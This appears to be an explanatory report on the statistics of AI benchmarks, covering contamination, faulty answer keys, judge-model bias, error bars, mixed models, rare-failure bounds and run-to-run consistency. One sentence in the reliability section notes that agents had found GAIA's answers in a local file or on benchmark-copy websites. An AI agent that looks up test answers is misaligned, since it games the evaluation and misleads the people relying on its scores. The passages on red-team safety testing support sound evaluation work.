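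CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's model was about eight months behind the leading US models. According to DeepSeek's own figures, it was level with models released about two months earlier. The model scored 90% on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91%. The gap was wider on PortBench, where DeepSeek's model scored 44% and Opus scored 60%, and on the ARC puzzles, where they scored 46% and 63%.

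Contamination could produce this pattern, but CAISI did not say that it had. The private tests also measure different skills from the public ones. DeepSeek's model trailed by a similar margin on CAISI's cybersecurity benchmark, which uses challenges from a university's online platform. The choice of benchmarks also matters, because DeepSeek chose which results to report, while CAISI committed to its full set of tests before seeing any results. A faulty setup is a less likely explanation because CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond score.

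CAISI cannot always use private tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) estimated the overall cyber ability of Moonshot's model from one public benchmark of 41 tasks, because the way the model was hosted limited which tests the evaluators could run. The estimate is therefore less certain than those for other models.

CAISI works for a government that is competing with China in AI. When it published its first evaluation of DeepSeek models in 2025, the NIST announcement quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying the report made it clear that "American AI dominates". This is a reason to value safeguards such as choosing the benchmarks in advance, though it doesn't show that the measurements were biased.

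### Wrong answer keys

A tester who keeps every question secret can still mark correct answers wrong if the answer key has errors. Princeton University researchers found that such errors in τ-bench had made AI agents look overconfident. They also warned NIST that answer-key errors can distort measures like calibration more than they distort accuracy.

Suppose an agent completes 90 of 100 tasks and states 90% confidence on each, so it is perfectly calibrated. If the answer key is wrong on 10 of the tasks it completed, its measured accuracy falls to 80%. That is a modest error in accuracy, but it makes the agent appear overconfident by 10 percentage points.

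OpenAI has measured how common such faults are in programming benchmarks. These benchmarks usually grade a model's code by running hidden tests on it rather than comparing it with a written answer key, and the tests can be wrong. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, all of which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks. That is about 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the whole benchmark is seriously flawed.

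Some tests required details that were missing from the task description. One required a function named `get_annotation`, so a working solution that used any other name failed. Others checked for features that nobody had asked the model to add.

These flaws increase the advantage a model gets from contamination. A model trained on the original fix may reproduce the required function name, while an equally capable model that wasn't trained on it fails. OpenAI found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems that had been in their training data, partly for this reason. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning reproduced a software setting that the hidden tests required but the task did not mention.

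OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. The best models' pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That is higher than the share of tasks that are sound, so models must have passed some of the broken ones, partly because some tests are too lenient and accept incomplete fixes. Grading errors can therefore raise a score as well as lower it.

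OpenAI sells models that these benchmarks rank, so it has an interest in the outcome. But it published worked examples from SWE-bench Verified that other programmers can check, and it criticized a benchmark it had helped create.

### Language models as graders

A program can grade a multiple-choice answer by comparing it with the key, but it can't easily grade an essay or a conversation. People can, and AVERI's staff graded the answers in the double-blind pilot, but human grading is slow and expensive. Many testers therefore use another language model as a judge. Researchers used such a judge to count the hidden rules they found in Kimi K3.1 Pro's work, so those counts depend on the judge's accuracy.

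A tester who knows how often a judge makes mistakes can predict how they change the score. Suppose a judge rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones. On a test of 100 questions, a model that answers 80 correctly will score 73, because the judge accepts 72 of its correct answers and 1 of its wrong ones. A model that answers 40 correctly will score 39. The better model still scores higher, but its lead shrinks from 40 points to 34.

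The ranking itself becomes unreliable if the judge's error rates differ between models. Suppose a second model is also right 80% of the time, but writes so persuasively that the judge accepts 25% of its wrong answers. It will score 77%, four points more than the first model. Testers can detect this by having people grade a sample of each model's answers and comparing those grades with the judge's.

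The SWE-Bench Pro audit gives some idea of how far people and AI graders disagree, although they were judging tasks, not answers. After a first filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, AI agents examined them and a researcher made the final decision, marking 200 as broken. Five engineers separately reviewed each task, and their reviews led to 249 being marked as broken. The engineers' judgments overlapped with the first process's fault types in 74% of cases. The engineers chose an overly lenient test as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

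### What hidden data cannot fix

Secrecy can make errors in an answer key harder to find. OpenAI's engineers could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified because they could read its tasks and tests. Outsiders can't do this with AITE, so they depend on NIST's own checks, which vary. Four experts independently inspected all the labeled diagrams for the quantum dot test. An expert only spot-checked the data for the genome test, though earlier work had validated the method behind its key.

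Hidden cases can also be unrepresentative. NIST took its genome images from difficult regions because most of the genome contains no variants. The resulting error rate may be a poor guide to a laboratory's routine work. The public safety videos are scripted, and most were filmed from a distance. NIST warns against expecting models to perform similarly on new data and tasks, though it hopes some generalization will be possible once the program has many more tests.

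The test task may also be easier than the real one. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, but the network had no active defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty. When there is an event in NIST's public safety test, the three frames come from its beginning, middle and end. A system monitoring a live camera feed would have to find those moments itself.

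## From a benchmark score to a claim about future questions

A benchmark score depends partly on chance, even when the questions are secret and the answer key is correct. A model that samples its answers may score higher on one run than on the next. It might also have scored higher or lower on another set of questions of the same kind, which matters if the tester wants to make a claim about questions outside the test.

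In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, February 2026), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues define two quantities that evaluators often report as one. Benchmark accuracy is a model's expected accuracy on exactly the questions in a benchmark. Generalized accuracy is its expected accuracy on the wider population of similar questions.

Benchmark accuracy is enough when people care only about the questions on the list. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving theory test whose questions are public. For most benchmarks, Wang argues, people care about the underlying ability, so the error bars must account for the choice of questions. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, applies benchmark accuracy more widely, including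 to comparisons of two models on the same problems. Both can be right, because the kind of accuracy a comparison needs depends on its purpose. A journalist reporting which model won on a public benchmark needs benchmark accuracy, while a buyer choosing a model for next month's work needs generalized accuracy.

### Deriving the two standard errors

Suppose a benchmark has n questions and the tester runs each one m times. The model answers question i correctly with probability pᵢ. Benchmark accuracy is the mean of pᵢ over the n questions, and generalized accuracy is the mean over the whole population of questions. The tester estimates both by the share of correct answers across all the runs.

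The uncertainty differs because a repeat of the test would change different things. For benchmark accuracy, the questions stay the same and only the answers vary. An answer scores 1 with probability pᵢ and 0 otherwise, so its variance, the average squared distance from its mean, is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). This is largest when the model is right half the time and zero when it is always right or always wrong. Averaging m independent runs divides the variance by m. The score is the sum of n such averages divided by n, so its variance is the sum of their variances divided by n²:

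Variance for benchmark accuracy = (1/n²) × Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/m

For generalized accuracy, a repeat would also draw new questions. A question's average result then varies because some questions are harder than others, which contributes Var(p), and because the model's answers vary, which contributes E[p(1 − p)]/m. The E stands for an average over the population of questions. These two contributions add up, and averaging n independent questions divides the total by n:

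Variance for generalized accuracy = (1/n) × [Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]/m]

Extra runs shrink only the part that contains m. Miller (2024) had derived the same split for generalized accuracy in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* and warned that, beyond some point, more runs barely help.

Suppose a model is always right on 120 of a benchmark's 200 questions, right half the time on 40, and always wrong on 40. Its mean accuracy is 70%. Only the 40 uncertain questions contribute to the variance for benchmark accuracy, which is 40 × 0.25 ÷ 200² = 0.00025 with one run. For generalized accuracy, let p be the model's chance of answering a given question correctly. Var(p) is 0.16 and E[p(1 − p)] is 0.05, so the variance is (0.16 + 0.05) ÷ 200 = 0.00105. The square root of the variance is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error.

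| Runs per question | Standard error for benchmark accuracy | Standard error for generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 points | 3.2 points |
| 10 | 0.5 points | 2.9 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.8 points |

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated tests. On a large test, the interval is usually the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. After ten runs, the interval is 69.0% to 71.0% for benchmark accuracy and 64.4% to 75.6% for generalized accuracy.

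The tester could have spent the money better by adding questions instead of repeating runs. Ten runs of 200 questions require 2,000 answers and give a standard error of 2.9 points for generalized accuracy, while a single run of 400 questions requires 400 answers and gives one of 2.3 points. But writing and checking a new question costs more than generating a new answer, so some repetition can still be worthwhile.

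### How much repeated runs help in practice

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured both parts of the variance for 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, with five runs per problem. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Unlimited runs per problem could therefore narrow the interval for generalized accuracy by only 14% for the median model and at most 23% for any model.

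Repetition may reduce variance more on other benchmarks. Miller calculates that it could remove up to two thirds of the variance if a model's chances of success were spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Zhou and colleagues also used a low temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model samples its answers, and they warn that their figures may not hold at higher temperatures.

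Lowering the temperature to get steadier scores doesn't solve the problem. In Miller's example, a model's chances of answering true/false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their variance, Var(p), is 1/12. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it is certain to get each question either right or wrong, and Var(p) rises to 1/4. This turns the noise between runs into differences between questions, which more runs can't average out.

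A common mistake is to pool all the runs as if every answer came from a new question. With five runs of the 200-question benchmark, a tester who treats the 1,000 answers as independent gets a standard error of 1.4 points. The correct figures are 0.7 for benchmark accuracy and 2.9 for generalized accuracy, so the pooled figure is about twice as large as it should be for the first and half as large as it should be for the second. Zhou and colleagues found that the pooled interval for the median model in their data was 1.96 times too wide for the fixed problems and 2.05 times too narrow for new ones.

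### When a lead on the benchmark proves nothing in general

Suppose a second model answers the same 200 questions ten times each. Like the first model, it is right half the time on the 40 uncertain questions. It always fails 24 questions that the first model always gets right, and always solves 16 that the first model always gets wrong. Its mean score is 66%, four points lower than the first model's.

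The first model is clearly better on these 200 questions. The standard error of its lead is 0.7 points, and the 95% interval runs from 2.6 to 5.4 points. For the wider population of questions, the standard error is 3.2 points and the 95% interval runs from −2.3 to 10.3 points. Because that interval includes zero, the test doesn't establish which model would do better on new questions. If the same pattern continued, the tester would need about 500 questions to rule out a tie.

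This calculation is a paired comparison, which uses the difference between the models on each question. Treating the two scores as unrelated would give a standard error of 4.1 points instead of 3.2. Pairing helps because the same questions tend to be hard for different models, so an unusually hard set lowers both scores.

Pairing also makes repeated runs more useful. When two models are very similar, most of the difference in difficulty between questions cancels out, leaving mainly noise between runs. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems. For two typical models scoring near 50%, an unpaired comparison of single runs needs a gap of about 11 points to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. Pairing alone reduces this to about 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over many runs reduces it to between 2 and 4. Repeated runs help less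 in the 200-question example because the models disagree more often, and ten runs reduce the standard error of the difference only from 3.9 points to 3.2.

Published rankings often include gaps too small to support a general claim. Zhou and colleagues could not distinguish 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbors in their ranking, even with paired comparisons. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for such comparisons, reanalyzed a public ranking and found that a third of the gaps between neighbors were not statistically significant. Readers can seldom check whether a gap is large enough. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, found statistical testing rare, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that only 16% of those benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or tests to compare results.

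### Related questions and short tests

The formula for generalized accuracy assumes that the tester drew each question independently. Many benchmarks instead contain groups of related questions, such as several about one passage of text. A model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. Miller found that accounting for these groups tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages.

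Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small model on school mathematics problems that researchers had generated from templates by changing details such as the numbers. The model's score had a standard error of 2.7 points on 100 problems from 100 templates, but 9.2 points on 100 problems from only 10 templates. The ordinary 95% interval was about as wide in both cases, so with 10 templates it captured the true value only 51% of the time.

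A standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of questions in each group and ρ measures how similar the results within a group are. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74, which gives a factor of 7.7 for groups of ten, so the 100 problems provided about as much information as 13 independent ones. The effect is weaker when grouped questions have less in common. Drawing 40 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified from only two software projects raised the standard error from 7.1 points to 9.0.

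The usual interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, show that this approximation makes the interval far too narrow on small benchmarks, and they advise against using it with fewer than a few hundred questions.

A model can get a perfect benchmark score and still fail some future questions of the same kind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports a score of 100.0 ± 0.0 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 30 mathematics problems. The standard error is zero because the model's results never varied. But a model that fails 5% of such problems has a 21% chance of solving 30 new ones in a row.

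### Mixed models

The methods so far use only the average score on each question. Keller and colleagues also test generalized linear mixed models (GLMMs), which are common in other sciences but rare in AI evaluation. A GLMM is a statistical model of the test results. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. Each AI model has an ability θ, and each question has a difficulty δ on the same scale. The chance of a correct answer is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). It is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher and 88% when it is two units higher.
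2. The difficulties are random draws from a distribution, usually a bell curve whose width the data determine. "Mixed" refers to the combination of fixed quantities, such as the abilities, with random ones.
3. A computer fits the abilities and difficulties to all the answers from all the AI models at once. A question that most of them miss gets a high difficulty.
4. Averaging the chance of success over the whole distribution of difficulties gives an AI model's generalized accuracy. If a third of all questions had a difficulty of −1, a third 0 and a third 1, a model with an ability of 1 would have chances of 88%, 73% and 50%, and a generalized accuracy of 70%.

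NIST staff applied the method to 22 leading language models on three benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (several languages). According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the study, GLMMs and simple averages gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy, but the GLMMs' confidence intervals were narrower. The simple method's intervals were valid for generalized accuracy but much too wide for benchmark accuracy. A GLMM's extra precision depends on its additional assumptions, and NIST limits its finding to GLMMs that are "well specified", meaning that those assumptions fit the data.

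The fitted difficulties can also reveal patterns in a benchmark that an average score does not show. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 models. Questions that their writers had labeled as hard for undergraduates, hard for graduates or fit for experts all had nearly the same median difficulty for the models. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for people and for language models, or that the labels may be wrong even for people. Either way, using such labels to balance an easy test against a hard one may not work.

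A GLMM can also separate variation between questions from variation between answers to the same question. A set of the tested models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, the models answered each question more consistently, but their accuracy varied more from question to question. Repeated runs would therefore narrow the interval less for the table task than for the logic task.

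### How mixed models can fail

The simplest GLMM assigns each question a single difficulty that applies to all AI systems. But systems have different strengths, and one may easily solve a question that a better system gets wrong. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), a study of how stable AI systems' reasoning is, found that such mismatches between systems and questions were among the largest sources of variation in its results, while differences between repeated runs accounted for about 1% of the variation. More elaborate GLMMs can include these mismatches but require estimating more quantities from the same answers.

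The tester can also assume the wrong shape for the distribution. If a benchmark contains one cluster of trivial questions and another of nearly impossible ones, a single bell curve does not describe either cluster. Groups of related questions also cause errors unless the tester adds the groups to the model.

Evaluators can check some of these assumptions if they have the result for every question. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) recommends factor analysis, which looks for sets of questions that models tend to get right or wrong together. Several unrelated sets would suggest that the benchmark measures more than one ability, or something irrelevant such as answer format.

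The formula in the first step comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. Exams usually have many candidates and few questions, while AI benchmarks have few models and many questions. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated 18,000 combinations of conditions drawn from six benchmarks. They found that the classical fitting methods could become impractical on large benchmarks. The faster methods could give unreliable model rankings and estimates of question difficulty when there were few models or when the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve. NIST's study covered 22 models, so these results are a reason for caution, though they don't show that its estimates are wrong.

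Ability also differs from accuracy. Some versions of the theory give more weight to questions that separate strong models from weak ones. *Position* (2025), a paper on what evaluators mean by capability, points out that two models with equal accuracy can then receive different ability estimates.

CAISI uses the simple version, without such weights, to combine many benchmarks into one scale. Each additional 400 points on this scale multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. In its May 2026 evaluation, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 ± 28 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 999 ± 27, so Opus had about three times the odds. The 28-point margin describes how precisely the data place a model on CAISI's own set of benchmarks, so it doesn't cover the disagreement with DeepSeek's more favorable figures.

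### Rare failures

Some systems must fail so rarely that a test may contain no failures at all. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − q)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for q gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

95% upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in this "rule of three" comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Iyer (2015), a NIST statistician, explained the rule to testers of fingerprint and face recognition. If 1,000 independent comparisons produce no false match, the tester can be 95% confident that the false match rate is at most 0.3%. The approximation works well for about 30 or more trials.

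Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 47,000 trials. A system that fails once in 100,000 trials on average, ten times better than required, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials and missing the target. Estimating the rate takes more data than showing that it is below a limit. By Iyer's "rule of 30", a tester needs about 30 failures to be 90% confident that the estimate is within 30% of the true rate, so estimating a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 300,000 trials.

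Safety tests of language models are much smaller. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 requests has a 59% chance of producing none on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. A clean result on AdvBench shows only that the rate of harmful output is probably below 0.57%. The largest set the paper reviewed has 2,100 requests, and a clean result there would lower that limit to 0.14%.

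Repeated runs can make a test look larger than it is. Suppose a tester runs 300 questions 100 times each and sees no failure in 30,000 answers. The average failure rate on those 300 questions is probably below 1 in 10,000. But the tester has only 300 independent questions from the wider population, so the upper limit on the failure rate for that population is about 1 in 100. The model could fail every time on nearly 1% of all questions, and the test might include none of them.

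Testing safeguards separately doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose a harmful answer gets out only if both a model and a filter fail, and each passes 15,000 tests without failing. Each then probably has a failure rate below 1 in 5,000. Multiplying these limits gives 1 in 25 million, but this is valid only if the failures are independent, and a request that causes the model to fail may also cause the filter to fail. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes a 2020 result that, without assuming independence, gives an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 for the pair, the same as 30,000 failure-free tests of the whole system would give.

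### When the questions are not a random sample

All these calculations describe the population from which the tester drew the questions. Few benchmarks are random samples of the questions that arise in use. *EvalSafetyGap* reports that 27% of the 445 reviewed benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, or taking whatever questions were easy to get. GPQA-Diamond contains only questions that both of its expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Scientists don't encounter questions selected that way in their work, so even the benchmark's generalized accuracy refers to an unusual population. Zhou and colleagues used the latest problems from a programming website, and they say that treating these as a random sample is an idealization.

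If a benchmark's mix of questions differs from the mix in actual use, adding more questions from the same benchmark mix does not correct the mismatch. A model that answers 80% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones correctly would have an expected score of 70% on a benchmark where 80% of the questions are easy. If half of the questions in use are hard, its accuracy there would be 55%. With 200 benchmark questions, the 95% interval around a score of 70% runs from about 64% to 76%. With 20,000, it runs from 69.4% to 70.6%. Both intervals exclude 55%, and the narrower one makes the wrong figure look more certain. *ASSERT* (2026), a paper on auditing generative AI, similarly warns that its own confidence intervals apply only to the conversations that the audit's design produces.

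The way a tester sets up the model can also change its score by more than the sampling error. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics with a prompt from its developer, Z.ai, and reported that scores were 5% to 10% lower without that prompt. The standard errors on those tests were between 0.8 and 1.4 points. Users who write their own prompts may get results well outside the published margins.

A tester who knows how the benchmark differs from actual use can sometimes adjust for it. In the example above, giving easy and hard questions equal weight produces the correct 55%. Qiu did something similar with SWE-bench Verified. Choosing software projects at random and then tasks within them had lowered the average score by 3 to 4 points, and reweighting by difficulty removed most of that error. But the tester needs to know the mix of questions in actual use, and the benchmark must contain some of every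 kind. If tenants start sending photos of broken boilers, reweighting 200 old text emails won't show how well the housing office's software reads the photos.

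## Average accuracy and consistency across repeated runs

Repeated runs add little precision to an estimate of a model's average accuracy on new questions. They are mainly useful for showing whether a model gets the same tasks right every time.

Suppose two models each try 100 tasks. Model A always solves the same 70 tasks and fails the other 30. Model B has a 70% chance of solving any task on any try. Both average 70%, but over five independent tries, Model A solves 70 tasks every time, while Model B solves only about 17 tasks every time, on average.

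| Result over five tries | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 70% | 70% |
| Right at least once | 70% | 99.8% |
| Right at least three times | 70% | 84% |
| Right all five times | 70% | 17% |

Model A fails on the same tasks in every run, so an office can plan for its failures, and voting across runs doesn't improve its accuracy. The office can't plan for Model B's failures, but if it can compare answers, taking the majority of five raises Model B's accuracy to 84%.

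The two models are the extremes. If tries are independent, any model that averages 70% must succeed five times out of five on between 17% and 70% of tasks, and neither the average nor a steady benchmark score shows where in that range it falls. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of programming agents, Claude Fable 5.1's results on individual tasks varied more from run to run than any other model's, but the changes canceled out across tasks, so its overall score was the most stable.

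### Measures of repeated success

If a model has probability p of solving a particular task, its chance of succeeding in at least one of k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and its chance of succeeding in all k is p^k. Researchers call the averages of these two values over a benchmark's tasks pass@k and pass^k. For two tries, the two measures add up to twice the model's average score. For example, Model A gets 70% on both measures and Model B gets 91% and 49%, so both totals are 140% and both models average 70%. So when two models have the same average, the one more likely to succeed at least once in two tries is less likely to succeed both times.

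Testers have to estimate these chances from a limited number of runs. If a model solves a task in five of six runs, raising 5/6 to the fourth power suggests a 48% chance of four successes in a row, but this method gives estimates that are too high on average. An unbiased method calculates how often four runs picked from the six would all be successes, which is one time in three. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which ran 507 business tasks 20 times each, used the simpler method and put GPT-5.2's rate of 20 successes in a row at 11.75%, but the model succeeded in all 20 runs on only 44 tasks, or 8.7%.

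Evaluators can also score consistency separately from success. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* uses (2p − 1)², where p is the observed success rate on a task. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds in half its runs scores 0. With only five runs per task, the score overstates the consistency of erratic agents. An agent with a true success rate of 50% should score 0, but it would often get four or five results of the same kind by chance, so its score would average 0.2.

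Users phrase the same request in different ways, so some testers also vary the wording. They can count the questions a model answers correctly in every wording, or divide its accuracy on reworded questions by its accuracy on the originals. The ratio may not show inconsistency, because accuracy stays the same if rewording changes some answers from right to wrong and an equal number from wrong to right.

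### Which measure suits which use

Average accuracy is enough when only the total number of errors matters, such as when an office tags thousands of old emails to find the most common complaints.

Measuring success in at least one try suits work where failed attempts do no harm and someone can recognize a correct result, such as writing code that must pass a good set of tests. Success in every try matters when each attempt takes effect immediately. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) points out that an agent that issues refunds or changes bookings can't count on retrying without consequences. Results on reworded requests matter most when members of the public write the requests.

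Which model is best can depend on whether it must succeed in at least one run or in every run. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once in five runs on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 Astra earned full credit in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Claude Opus 5.5. A programmer who can check several attempts would do better with Opus, while one who needs a single attempt to be right would prefer Astra.

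Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test of reading scientific images, counts a task as solved only if the model gets it right in all three runs, because scientists can't rely on a result that changes between runs. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each got about three quarters of the 161 tasks right at least once, but Kimi got only 45% right all three times, compared with 63% for Astra.

### Accuracy and reliability in AI agents

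The Princeton researchers who commented on NIST's draft guidance have made the broadest attempt to measure these differences. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, split their four parts of reliability into 12 metrics:

- Consistency covers outcomes, the types of action an agent takes, the order of its actions, and its use of resources such as time and money.
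- Robustness covers tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions.
- Predictability covers calibration, discrimination and the Brier score, all of which use the agent's stated confidence.
- Safety covers how often an agent breaks rules and how much harm results.

The first version of the study tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs. The final version covers 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Agents attempted each task five times on two benchmarks, GAIA (165 research and web browsing tasks) and τ-bench (only the 26 verified customer service tasks). The researchers also reworded instructions and made tools fail on purpose. They set the temperature to zero where they could, but results still varied for reasons such as rounding differences and server load.

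Accuracy rose much more than reliability. The overall reliability score, which leaves out safety, improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

Part of the gap between accuracy and reliability comes from how the researchers define reliability. Across the 15 agents in the tracker, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges from 0.69 to 0.87. Weak agents already have fairly high reliability scores because failing every time counts as consistent. The least accurate agent has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than most other agents. The slow rise in reliability scores therefore doesn't mean that agents have made little progress toward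 succeeding every time.

The tracker also corrects an error in the first version, whose formula gave a task a score of zero unless all five runs had the same outcome. *New Paper* had reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75% using that formula, while the tracker's scores range from 0.55 to 0.87. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan also stopped agents from finding GAIA's answers in a local file or on websites that host copies of the benchmark.

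### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, applied a stricter standard to questions that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The Google researchers wrote 544 questions, grouped into 136 families of four closely related ones, and ran each question six times on 18 models. From these runs they estimated how often a model would get 16 out of 16 if asked each of the four questions in a family four times.

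The five best models got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try. On the 16-answer measure, they averaged 86%.

| Model | One try | Same question, four tries | Four related questions, four tries each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 76.3% | 41.6% |
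| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Most of GPT-6.2 Astra's drop to 86% comes from requiring four different questions to be right. Asking it the same question four times instead of once lowers its score by only 0.3 points. The drop doesn't show that the model fails at random, since a model that always failed the same 2.5% of questions could fail up to 10% of families. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall comes from questions that a model failed in all six runs and half from questions where its results varied.

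Even consistent failures are hard to predict. When one of the 12 best models failed any of the four versions in a question family, it usually had trouble with only one and answered the other three correctly every time. Many models often failed the same version. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models did so. A tester who had tried only one of the other three versions would probably have missed the problem.

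The scores are a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development. The strict measure also magnifies grading errors, since one wrongly marked answer can change a whole family's score. The study also doesn't show that people would do better under the same rule. People answered one question from each family, once, and got 90.8% right. If their errors were independent, they would get all four questions in a family right only 68% of the time.

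### Same accuracy, different profiles

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, measured the effect of wording alone. They had a language model rephrase the questions in six benchmarks, kept the versions that AI judges considered equivalent, and tested more than 20 models on at least five wordings of each question. Human reviewers agreed with the judges on 97% to 98% of the pairs they checked. The researchers define a question's accessibility as the share of its wordings that a model answers correctly, and the model's accessibility profile as the spread of these shares across a benchmark.

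Four models were within 2.8 points of each other in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but the share of problems they solved in every wording differed by up to 11.1 points. In 53% of 118 pairs of models with nearly equal average scores, one model was ahead when a single success in five wordings was enough, and the other was ahead when all five had to succeed. Most of these reversals were small, and the gap between the models exceeded 2 points under both criteria in only 11 pairs.

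Rewording a question usually changed the result more than repeating it word for word. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, two answers from the Qwen-3 8B model differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different. A tester who repeats one fixed prompt will therefore tend to overestimate how consistently a model answers people who word the same question differently.

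### After accuracy reaches its ceiling

Developers often retire a benchmark once the best systems score near 100%. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) kept using one such benchmark, CORE-Bench, in which an agent gets the code and data from a scientific paper and must reproduce the results. Once agents could finish most tasks, their logs revealed faults that weaker agents had never reached, including 15 tasks with errors and 20 that allowed shortcuts. On a corrected set of 39 tasks, one agent solved all of them and several others each missed one.

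Agents with similar accuracy still differed in cost and consistency. Accuracy also depended on the scaffold, the software around the model. GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of tasks with one scaffold and 51.3% with another. In a small randomized trial on 20 other papers, working with an agent cut the time people needed by about half. The true reduction was probably larger, because a fifth of the sessions without an agent hit the three-hour limit before the person had finished.

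### Will better models close the gap?

The gap between average accuracy and consistency must close as accuracy approaches 100%, because a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent. If its tries are independent, a model that averages 99% must succeed five times out of five on at least 95% of tasks. Over 100 tries, that minimum falls to 37%. Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents working alone in high-stakes settings would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before consistency stopped being a concern.

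Several recent results suggest that the gap between average accuracy and consistency is narrowing. On *APIFlow-Bench*, which ran 467 tasks five times each, the leading models scored 2 to 4 points lower when all five runs had to succeed than on average, while the small GPT-5.4-mini scored 26 points lower. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that newer models repeated their successes more often on every benchmark it used except HealthBench. On Humanity's First Exam, GPT-6 Astra scored 83.4% on the 16-answer measure and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. In the CORE-Bench study, the most accurate of five agents was also the most consistent.

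Harder tasks still produce wide gaps between accuracy and consistency. On the business tasks in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, GPT-6 Astra averaged 58%, and its estimated rate of 20 successes in a row was 47%. Kimi K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once in 20 runs, but its estimated rate of 20 in a row was only 18%. In the Princeton tracker, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors, although both were more accurate.

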